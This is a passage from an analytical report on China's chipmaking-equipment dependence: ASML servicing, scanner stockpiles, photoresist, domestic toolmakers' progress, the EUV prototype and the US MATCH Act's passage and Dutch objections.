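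ASML is allowed to do routine maintenance in China, but the rules already limit what it can provide. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said in April 2024 that it could service restricted systems "but not with U.S. content", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. He said this affected only a few machines. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the House committee links to Huawei. US officials had approved none of the applications of this kind that the committee reviewed. But ASML can ship most items from the Netherlands without US permission.

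ASML is also not allowed to make upgrades that greatly improve a scanner's performance. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese factories have upgraded their scanners anyway by buying second-hand stages, optics, sensors and control systems and hiring independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, to install them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* notes that officials struggle to tell an ordinary replacement part from an upgrade, especially when the scanner's maker isn't doing the work.

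Access to software also limits Chinese chip factories. A December 2024 US rule restricts licences for software that could unlock DUV scanners for multi-patterning, though Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to write their own.

### Whether yields would fall within 18 months

IO+ writes that Chinese factories would face "degrading yields within 12–18 months" without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source. ChinaTalk reports a stronger claim, that every machine would stop working within a year, but attributes it only to "some experts" and doubts it.

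In October 2022, the US began requiring a licence for Americans to service China's advanced chip factories, which allows a partial test of how much the factories need that help. Two months later, the US added YMTC, which makes storage chips, to its Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* reports that by 2026 the company's first two plants could process 200,000 wafers a month and it was preparing to open a third. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports that YMTC ranked third in the world by NAND shipments in the second quarter. SMIC introduced its N+3 process three years after the American engineers left.

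These results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse within 18 months, but the test has serious limitations. Chinese factories did not lose all American help, because officials licensed some sales. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates and received 110, though probably for less advanced equipment. The factories also had local substitutes for many American machines. YMTC depends less than SMIC on fine lithography, because it increases capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells. Most importantly, ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing their own machines throughout.

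Scanners provide weaker evidence. If Wennink was right, a few of the most sensitive ones were no longer getting new American parts from ASML by April 2024 at the latest, and SMIC still brought N+3 into production afterwards. But ASML's engineers were presumably still maintaining those machines, and SMIC may have got the parts elsewhere.

Some of the expertise would stay in China after a withdrawal. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, often through local subcontractors, and ChinaTalk expects them to stay and do the same work for Chinese employers at higher pay. But ASML may send engineers from the Netherlands for some specialised repairs, and local staff cannot make Zeiss lenses.

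The claim of 12–18 months is therefore plausible for a gradual loss of accuracy on the finest layers, but nobody has shown it. A sudden halt is unlikely. Factories could take parts from some scanners to repair others, which is easier when about 270 are the same type. If Beijing prioritized AI chips, it might keep a few dozen scanners working well for several years by using the rest for parts. China would then mostly lose production of older chips and memory at first.

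### Who has three years of scanners

The Financial Times reported in early September 2026 that CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory makers, had enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion. Clubic's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* attributes the figure to a single Financial Times source. Other coverage, including IO+, *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026) and Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik*, repeats the same report, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

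Both companies plan large expansions. Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* puts the capacity of CXMT's three existing factories at about 100,000 wafers a month each. If CXMT has already bought the scanners for this expansion, a ban on new sales might not affect the company until about 2029.

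The report does not say that SMIC has a similar reserve. Even if SMIC has one, scanners are useful only to a factory that can get everything else it needs, and Zhao Haijun had warned investors that SMIC might not be able to.

A factory can take a lens or a stage from a crated scanner to repair a broken one, but it then cannot use the crated scanner to expand. If the Dutch government banned both sales and servicing, the memory makers would have to use their three-year reserve of scanners for repairs as well as expansion, and it would run out sooner.

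### Photoresist, components and design software

Chinese chip factories depend most on foreign photoresist for the finest layers of their chips. Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist used in immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. AI Futures Project gives a similar figure for the resists used in older DUV scanners. Japan's 2023 export controls cover equipment, so its resist makers remain largely free to sell to China.

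A factory can't store several years' supply of photoresist, because the chemical deteriorates, usually within about a year. Engineers tune each layer of a chip to a particular photoresist, so even a good Chinese substitute could take months to adopt. Japan could therefore stop advanced production faster by withholding photoresist than the Netherlands could by withholding scanners. But a general ban would also affect ordinary chips, and Japanese companies would lose a large market.

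Chinese toolmakers also rely on foreign components. TrendForce (2026) reports that the new Chinese immersion scanners still contain critical parts from Japan. Zeiss is the only supplier of ASML's most important optics, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop business if it lost Zeiss for a long period. Chinese scanner makers have no equivalent supplier. Withholding components would slow China's attempts to replace the foreign machines in its factories, though it would not stop factories that are already running.

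Design software is the easiest of these inputs to keep using after a ban. Huawei has designed several generations of Kirin and Ascend chips since losing its American licences in 2020. A cut-off would still deny Chinese designers updates and support, which they need most when moving to a new process. In May 2025 Washington began requiring licences for sales of design software to China generally, but it withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce.

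### What governments could withhold now

Scanner servicing and parts are probably the most useful inputs left to withhold if the aim is to reduce the number of chips China can make with its existing machines. China can replace many of the engineers, but not yet the best optics or stages. The first effects of a ban might appear within one or two years, but this is a judgement, not a measurement, and nobody outside the factories knows how many parts they have stored. The ban would work only if Dutch and Japanese suppliers joined in and officials could keep parts off the second-hand market.

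Withholding photoresist would work faster, probably within months, because photoresist spoils in storage. It would also be the hardest measure to target, since governments would struggle to cut off SMIC's AI chip production while still supplying another Chinese factory that makes chips for cars.

A ban on new immersion scanners would take longer to have an effect. CXMT and YMTC may be able to keep expanding until 2029, and SMIC could obtain scanners from older lines. Foundries that make 28 nm chips and have no scanners in reserve would be affected first. The Economist article notes that China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of those chips, so a ban would also hurt foreign buyers.

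Foreign governments have the least leverage over China in etching and deposition machines, and that leverage is shrinking as Chinese toolmakers improve. A joint export ban on these machines could delay new factories now, while Chinese toolmakers cannot fill every order, but it would also give those toolmakers the customers who still buy foreign machines.

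## How quickly Chinese toolmakers are replacing foreign equipment

Chinese companies supplied about 35 percent of the equipment that China's chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* attributes these figures to China's semiconductor industry association. The 2025 share exceeded Beijing's target of 30 percent. But while Chinese toolmakers sell a large share of the machines that clean and etch wafers, they sell almost none of the scanners that print the finest layers.

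### Local shares by type of machine

| Type of machine | Leading Chinese companies | Local share of purchases, 2025 | Most advanced known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | High, but no reliable percentage | Not disclosed |
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% | Mostly older nodes; some machines near the standard for advanced chips |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | Over 40% | Mostly older nodes; some machines near the standard for advanced chips |
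| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse, SiCarrier | 25% | Not disclosed |
| Lithography | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | 18% | 90 nm in production; 28 nm on trial |

The percentages are from Tom's Hardware. There is none for cleaning, but Economics Observatory, a British site where academics explain economic questions, ranks it among the steps in which China is highly self-sufficient, along with etching, stripping off used photoresist and polishing wafers flat. Foreign technology is still critical for inspection, lithography, coating wafers with photoresist and ion implantation, which fires atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts.

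The last column is the least certain, because toolmakers rarely say which production lines use their machines. In one of the few specific examples, CSIS says Naura reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. That is a large share, but 28 nm is an older technology, and TSMC introduced its own 28 nm process in 2011. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint says China has broadened its capabilities faster than it has deepened them.

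The 18 percent for lithography looks much too high if it is a share of spending. ASML earned about €9.5 billion in China in 2025, mostly from machines, so an 18 percent share would mean Chinese companies sold roughly €2 billion of lithography equipment. Yet AI Futures Project describes sales of the best scanner from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) as negligible. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* gives SMEE 4 percent of the world market for i-line scanners, a much older type that prints coarse layers. Most of the 18 percent consists of tools for old processes and for packaging, so the figure probably counts machines rather than spending.

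### What the overall percentages count

Bernstein puts Chinese suppliers' overall share of chipmaking-tool sales in China at under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times. The industry association's figure for 2025 is well above Bernstein's for 2026, although both seem to describe purchases in a given year.

Company revenues fit Bernstein's figure better. Naura had revenue of about $4 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, or $5.3 billion a year at that rate, and ACM Research had $0.9 billion. China spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment in 2024 and somewhat less in 2025. If it spent $45 billion, a 35 percent share for Chinese toolmakers would be nearly $16 billion. AMEC, SiCarrier and the remaining companies, all smaller than Naura, would have had to supply more than $9 billion. The association may be counting machines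 instead of spending, which would raise the Chinese share because Chinese models are cheaper, or it may be leaving out foreign-owned plants.

Another figure puts China's self-sufficiency in equipment at 13.6 percent in 2024. CSIS gives 25 percent for the same year, and Bernstein's two figures imply about 19 percent if the rise between them was steady. The 13.6 percent figure is closer to Bernstein's estimate, but it comes without a definition, so it can't be used to determine which of the other two is right.

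Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. YMTC's third plant in Wuhan has reportedly met that threshold. A factory can comply by buying Chinese machines for the easy steps and foreign ones for the rest, and it doesn't have to replace equipment it already owns. Economics Observatory cites a separate projection of 50 percent self-sufficiency by 2025 for semiconductors generally, not for equipment.

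None of these figures measures the Chinese share of installed machines. If Chinese suppliers had 9 percent of sales every year from 2017 to 2021, their share then rose steadily to 26 percent in 2026, and total spending stayed the same each year, they would have supplied about 14 percent of the equipment bought over the decade. The figures also don't measure the share of process steps that run on Chinese machines. Even a factory that used Chinese machines for 95 percent of its steps could be unable to make chips without a foreign scanner for the rest.

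### What a scanner has to do

In a DUV immersion scanner, a laser sends pulses of 193 nm light through the mask and then through a column of lenses, which shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size. The scanner prints a wafer in roughly 90 small fields, one after another. During each exposure, one stage moves the mask while another moves the wafer, and the two must stay in step to within nanometres. Sensors find marks left by earlier layers so that the new pattern lines up with them. The remaining misalignment is called overlay.

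ASML's best immersion scanners can process 330 wafers an hour, or about eight exposures a second, with an overlay of 2.5 nm. A factory needs both speed and precise overlay, so it isn't enough for a rival to match the overlay by moving the stages slowly, or to match the speed with poor overlay.

Chinese companies seem to be furthest behind in lenses. TrendForce reports that some Chinese prototypes also use foreign light sources. There is little public information about stages and alignment, but a government contract that SMEE won in December 2025 gives one figure for overlay error. The contract, worth about $16 million, was for a scanner that uses 248 nm light. It specified a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's best scanner. That may be good enough for coarse layers, but some cuts on SMIC's N+3 process can tolerate an error of only about 5 nm.

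### SMEE's record

SMEE has been trying to build Chinese scanners since 2002, and the most advanced one it regularly produces is a 90 nm-class dry scanner. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested the country's scanners, and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs".

A social media post in December 2023 suggested that SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner, the SSA800, was ready. TechInsights' *SMEE’s 193nm Immersion Tool* reports that comments about it soon disappeared from WeChat, and Tom's Hardware found that no factory had ever used the machine. In The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*, an anonymous industry expert said that SMEE had been promising a 28 nm scanner "in half a year" for about ten years,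 and the public record shows much the same pattern.

This history is a good reason to ask for evidence when the news reports a Chinese scanner. Outsiders can't buy one and take it apart as they can a phone. Taking a chip apart doesn't show which machines made it either, so even a good processor would not prove that a Chinese scanner had worked.

### The immersion scanners from Shanghai

The newer effort began with Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022. It came out of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported links to Huawei. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) reports that SiCarrier is a shareholder in Yuliangsheng and is also investing in EUV. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* that by September 2025 SMIC had begun testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, which can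 print 28 nm-class chips in single exposures and might reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. SMIC hoped to use it on a production line from 2027.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to build about five that year and 20 in 2027. Potkin's Reuters article, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Two state-owned shareholders had set it up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital, and it had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

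Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five scanners and that chip factories had begun testing them. Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* cites a September Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng was aiming for twelve machines by the end of the year. Yuliangsheng and Aishengna share an address and engineers, so the five delivered and the twelve planned may well include the same machines.

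The words "mass production" overstate what has happened. It helps to separate four stages:

- A prototype shows that a machine can work in a laboratory.
- A trial tool runs test wafers for outside engineers, who look for faults.
- A production tool makes chips for sale, at an acceptable speed and yield, for months at a time.
- A fleet is enough production tools to supply a large part of an industry.

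Aishengna's scanners are trial tools, even if it builds them on an assembly line. After the Reuters report, JP Morgan's analysts wrote that making a handful of scanners was different from making ones fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has not published figures for any of these.

If Aishengna meets its targets, China will have 25 of these scanners by the end of 2027, compared with the 343 immersion scanners it has imported from ASML. That is few for the whole industry, but it could matter for AI chips. About 24 ASML scanners running at half speed could handle the 20,000 advanced wafers a month that Nikkei estimated for China. The 25 Chinese scanners could therefore handle about 7,000 a month if they were a third as productive as those and their overlay was good enough for the finest layers. SMIC is reportedly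 already trying the 28 nm scanner on 7 nm-class patterns. It might also use Chinese scanners only for coarser layers, which would free its ASML machines for the difficult ones.

### Huawei's network and the foreign parts

A scanner company needs hundreds of suppliers to improve their parts at the same time, and a chipmaker willing to risk wafers on an unfinished machine. Huawei has been organising both. The Financial Times reported that it invests in lithography suppliers, helps them get their machines into factories such as SMIC's, and tests Yuliangsheng's scanner on its own lines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, calling this "a project management role". Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

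Huawei's investments suggest where it sees gaps. Its venture capital arm, Habo, and another Huawei-backed fund have put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes high-precision optics. Zhiqi's former parent company, Castech, is a leading producer of laser crystals and has named both ASML and Huawei as customers. That experience is relevant, but making a complete projection lens requires much more than making crystals.

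Yuliangsheng's scanner currently uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to the Financial Times's sources. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so if the report is right, Yuliangsheng must have got the lenses indirectly. One possible source is old ASML scanners, which Chinese auctions were still selling in October 2025. A lens from a retired scanner is enough for a prototype, but building 20 scanners a year would take a steady supply, and removing lenses from working ASML machines would add little to China's total number of scanners.

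The new scanners also contain critical Japanese parts. Van Gerven reports that most of the components are Chinese, but nobody has published a full list. Counting parts would be misleading anyway, because a scanner with thousands of Chinese brackets, cables and pumps still depends on Germany if its lens is German. TrendForce reports that delays at local suppliers also slowed production in 2026.

Chinese toolmakers can therefore raise their share of sales while still relying on foreign parts. That reliance could fall quickly if Zhiqi or another company learns to make the lenses, but the sales figures would not show the drop.

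### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine (Potkin, *Exclusive-How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*). Two people with knowledge of the project said a team that included former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced EUV scanners are about the size of a school bus. The team made it larger to get more power after failing to copy ASML's dimensions.

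The sources said the former ASML staff made the project possible. Recruits worked under false names. Signing bonuses in China's wider drive to recruit chip experts started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

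Optics are again the main weakness. EUV scanners use mirrors because lenses absorb EUV light, and the researchers have struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics made the prototype operational by guiding the light through its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Meeting either date would be a big achievement, but a few working chips would not show that a factory could afford to run the machine.

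China has said little since then to narrow the dates. In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei told international journalists that China was developing EUV equipment, but he did not say when it would be ready, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) treated his remarks as confirmation of the project. The remarks make the project's existence more certain, though few people doubted it by then, and give no information about its progress.

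Other groups are working on light sources. A scanner with a weak source has to expose each field for longer, so it prints fewer wafers. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about 600 watts for ASML's production sources. A team under Lin Nan, who once led ASML's light-source technology, is working on a source that turns 3.42 percent of its laser energy into EUV light, while commercial use requires about 5.5 percent.

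Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024, displayed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in 2026 and claimed an output of more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that the company gives a laser power of 1,000 watts and an efficiency above 2 percent, which would produce about 20 watts where the light is created. ASML measures its power after collecting the light, which loses some of it, so comparing the two companies' figures understates the gap. Langdao also says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese, but does not specify whether that is by number or by value. TrendForce expects the company to need another three to five years to commercialise its technology.

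### ASML's timetable as a yardstick

| Stage | ASML's EUV | China's immersion DUV | China's EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2001 | By 2025 | Early 2025 |
| Trial tool | 2006 | September 2025 | Not yet |
| Production tool | 2019 | SMIC's target is 2027 | Not yet |
| Fleet | From 2020, with TSMC's 5 nm chips | Not yet | Not yet |

ASML took five years to go from its first EUV prototype to demonstration tools that could print, and another 13 to get from those tools to chips on sale. If China needed the same 18 years from its 2025 prototype, it would first sell EUV-made chips in 2043.

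AI Futures Project uses a more careful version of this comparison to forecast when Chinese scanners will make advanced chips on a large commercial scale. The industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research tool, in 1988, to TSMC's first production of 7 nm chips, in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting from the first 248 nm scanners gives a later date. ASML's dates from 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips, and adding 27 years to SMEE's, from 2011, gives 2038. The same method puts Chinese EUV between 2038 and 2044.

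The project then matches each Chinese machine with an old ASML one. It considers Yuliangsheng's 2025 scanner similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to build a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC was making 7 nm chips three years later. At that pace, China would reach 7 nm with its own scanners between 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the project roughly equates the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 or 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039.

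These results depend on which ASML machine each Chinese tool is matched with. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, which AI Futures Project dates to 2009. Using that match brings the range for 7 nm-capable DUV forward to 2031–2034. China's EUV machine has only produced light, so it is arguably closer to ASML's 2001 prototype than to the tools on which outside engineers ran wafers. Matching it with the 2001 prototype would make the EUV date later.

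China could plausibly develop lithography machines faster than ASML did. It can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried in its EUV source before settling on tin. It can also hire ASML's former engineers, take apart ASML's machines and spend without waiting for a commercial return. SMIC already makes 7 nm-class chips on ASML's immersion scanners, so it has to qualify a new scanner but not invent a new process.

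ASML, however, could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both already among the best in the world. It also tested its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, while the chipmakers available to Chinese scanner companies have less experience making the most advanced chips. Chinese EUV scanners would also need a suitable photoresist, which Chinese companies have barely begun to develop.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's progress. In March 2026, he predicted that the country would have fully domestic DUV scanners and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. His EUV prediction is closer to AI Futures Project's forecast than it sounds, since ASML's EUV tools were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

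It seems reasonable to expect Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm-class chips in volume in the early 2030s, given how much SMIC already knows. EUV is likely to take longer. Even if China needed only half of the 12 to 14 years that AI Futures Project allows between the prototype and large-scale production, it would not reach large-scale production until 2031 or 2032.

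## Whether governments can close the gaps in the equipment controls

China will probably not have many of its own immersion scanners for 7 nm-class chips until the early 2030s. Until then, controls can slow it only if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan stop Chinese factories from getting the machines, parts and repairs that China cannot supply. These governments have left several gaps in the controls, which Chinese buyers have used, often legally.

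### Five gaps in the controls

Governments take months to write rules and persuade allies to match them, and buyers stock up in the meantime. The Dutch limits on the best immersion scanners came almost a year after the US rules of October 2022, and China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose sharply in 2023. Older immersion models stayed on sale, and China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, according to the Economist article *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times.

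Many US rules apply to particular factories or companies, because the same etching machine can help make an AI chip or a chip for a washing machine. A restricted company's neighbour or partner may still be able to buy the equipment. In 2024, for example, Lam Research sold less to Chinese companies already under US restrictions and much more to companies that Washington restricted only later. Nobody has shown that the second group was buying for the first, but such purchases are hard to prevent when the rules apply only to named customers.

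The three governments also restrict different things. US rules restrict sales to many named Chinese companies, while Dutch and Japanese rules mostly restrict types of machine. Tokyo Electron could therefore sell more in 2024 to Chinese companies that the US restricts than Applied Materials, Lam and KLA combined.

The controls also leave gaps in parts and servicing. Many foreign parts fall outside US rules, and China's new immersion scanners contain critical parts from Japan. Americans have needed a licence since 2022 to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but companies from allied countries were still servicing machines in SMIC's most advanced factory in late 2025.

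Governments could close most of these gaps by applying the same controls to every buyer in China. Customs officers would then need to know only what a machine is and where it is going, but the controls would also stop sales to factories that make chips for cars.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act in the House in April 2026. In his office's press release, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), McGuire says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. Both governments would therefore have a lot to lose from tighter controls.

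The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), combined two kinds of ban. One would stop anyone from selling machines anywhere in China if China cannot make them in large numbers at a comparable standard, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. Officials would draw up the list of banned machines, but it had to include all immersion DUV scanners and all cryogenic etching machines.

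The other ban covered nearly everything that US law can reach, but only for three kinds of buyer: factories making advanced chips, all the factories of five companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC), and Chinese toolmakers. Including the toolmakers would help close the gap in the controls on parts. The bill also defined servicing broadly to include remote help, software updates and training.

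US officials would ask allied governments to adopt equivalent rules. If an ally had not done so within 150 days, the United States would have to apply its own controls to that country's exports. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

The bill offered two main ways to control a machine built in the Netherlands. Washington could claim jurisdiction over foreign products that contain any controlled US content or are made with US technology. It could also restrict what ASML does with American components, such as Cymer's light sources, which would be a powerful threat.

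### How the bill changed

Baumgartner's committee substitute, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave allies more time and softened the rule on servicing. In June he offered a version for the annual defence bill, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which kept both changes.

| | As introduced, April 2026 | Committee substitute, April, and June amendment |
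|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply covered factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences to service machines there | Policy of denial | Licence required, with no instruction to refuse |
| Expiry of the act | After five years | After five years |

The June amendment no longer names cryogenic etching machines, though officials could still add them if China has no comparable product. It also doesn't name Huawei or Hua Hong. A Huawei factory making advanced chips would still face the broad ban, but a Hua Hong factory making only older chips might not. The amendment covers scanners by referring to an existing US control category but leaves out one of that category's technical limits.

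The Senate's version keeps the 150-day deadline and 90-day extension, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the act. But Washington would have to impose controls only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm national security. The House version gives allies more time but is stricter about the result, because it forbids officials from using the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

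Any deadline gives Chinese companies another chance to stock up. They bought 89 immersion scanners from ASML in 2025. At that rate they could buy about 37 more in 150 days, or 73 in 300 days, the longest period the House version allows. Seventy-three is about a fifth of all the immersion scanners that China has imported from ASML. The Dutch government could prevent this by refusing licences during the talks, but the bill would not require it to.

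### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that members approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The margin was comfortable, though several other export-control bills passed 44 to 0 the same day. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". This overstates what the bill can do, since SMIC would keep the machines it already owns.

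Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. On 12 November, Mast and two other House chairmen publicly called for this (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

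Eastland's sources said Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measure (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it in the defence bill. But in early December, Congress had not passed the bill or released its final text, and the White House could still ask for changes.

Eastland's sources said the final version would require companies to get US permission to service restricted tools, instead of banning the work. That matches the House's approach to servicing, but doesn't show which deadline the negotiators chose. Allies would have eight months, according to The Economist, which could mean the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus its full extension. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December, the earliest deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the latest in late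 October.

### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government's main objection is that Washington has no right to decide what a Dutch company may sell. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own security and export policy, and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to November reports by Freedom Bunker (*America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026) and Stanciuc (*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters.

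Sjoerdsma and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, used this argument to lobby against the act in Washington. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the act did not pass. Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Germany also objected, and the European Commission joined the Dutch in calling on Congress to drop the act.

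The Dutch restrict many scanners themselves, but they object to Washington deciding for them. Americans who support the act reply that Dutch and Japanese companies have profited from US restraint. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says in the press release that foreign suppliers can "free ride" and "backfill". Tokyo Electron's sales support this complaint, though they don't show that a threat would work better than negotiation.

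Amuse on X argues that negotiation has worked. During Trump's first term, American officials could not block the sale of an EUV scanner themselves because it contained too little American content, but they persuaded the Dutch to let the licence lapse. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, after the United States had started to control them.

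The EUV example is strong because China still has no EUV scanner from ASML. The 2024 example is much weaker. The Dutch took about 11 months to match the licensing requirement in the US rule of October 2023, and Chinese chipmakers still bought almost as many immersion scanners in 2025 as in 2024.

European politicians also complain of a double standard. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, said it made no sense for Washington to block European machines while American companies could still sell AI chips to China. His complaint was fair in November, but the defence bill may also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would weaken his complaint but not fully answer it, because the ban would not cover the older H200.

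Europe and America also disagree about the main threat. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research institute, argues that Russia is Europe's main security problem and that Washington's apparent friendliness towards Vladimir Putin has made Europeans suspicious. The Dutch may reasonably object to bearing the cost of America's priority when America seems less committed to Europe's. This makes voluntary compliance with the equipment controls less likely.

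ASML argues that a ban would create captive customers for Chinese toolmakers. That argument applies more to etching machines than to immersion scanners, so dropping cryogenic etching from the list of named machines makes the bill slightly less vulnerable to it.

### Ordinary chips and minerals

The Economist warns that a ban on new DUV machines would tighten supplies of 28 nm chips, most of which come from China. Carmakers and electronics companies use these chips in large numbers. It says supplies of older memory chips would tighten too, just as buyers are hoping that new Chinese factories will bring down soaring prices.

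The bill would not shut existing 28 nm factories, so any shortage would come from capacity that was never added. Its severity would depend on how quickly factories elsewhere expanded. Memory supplies may be safer than the Economist suggests, at least at first, because CXMT and YMTC reportedly have scanners in reserve. Existing foreign-owned plants in China could also keep buying equipment under an exemption, but it would not cover new plants.

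Some supporters want China to make fewer ordinary chips. Baumgartner's office says that US weapons and infrastructure already contain Chinese-made chips, and Moolenaar wants the next decade of growth in chipmaking to happen in the United States and allied countries. The aim is coherent but has little to do with AI, and car buyers would pay part of the cost. A ban limited to factories making advanced chips would spare car buyers but reopen the gap in the controls between neighbouring factories.

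China could also retaliate by withholding minerals. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, soon after Washington extended controls to affiliates of Chinese companies it had already restricted, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year.

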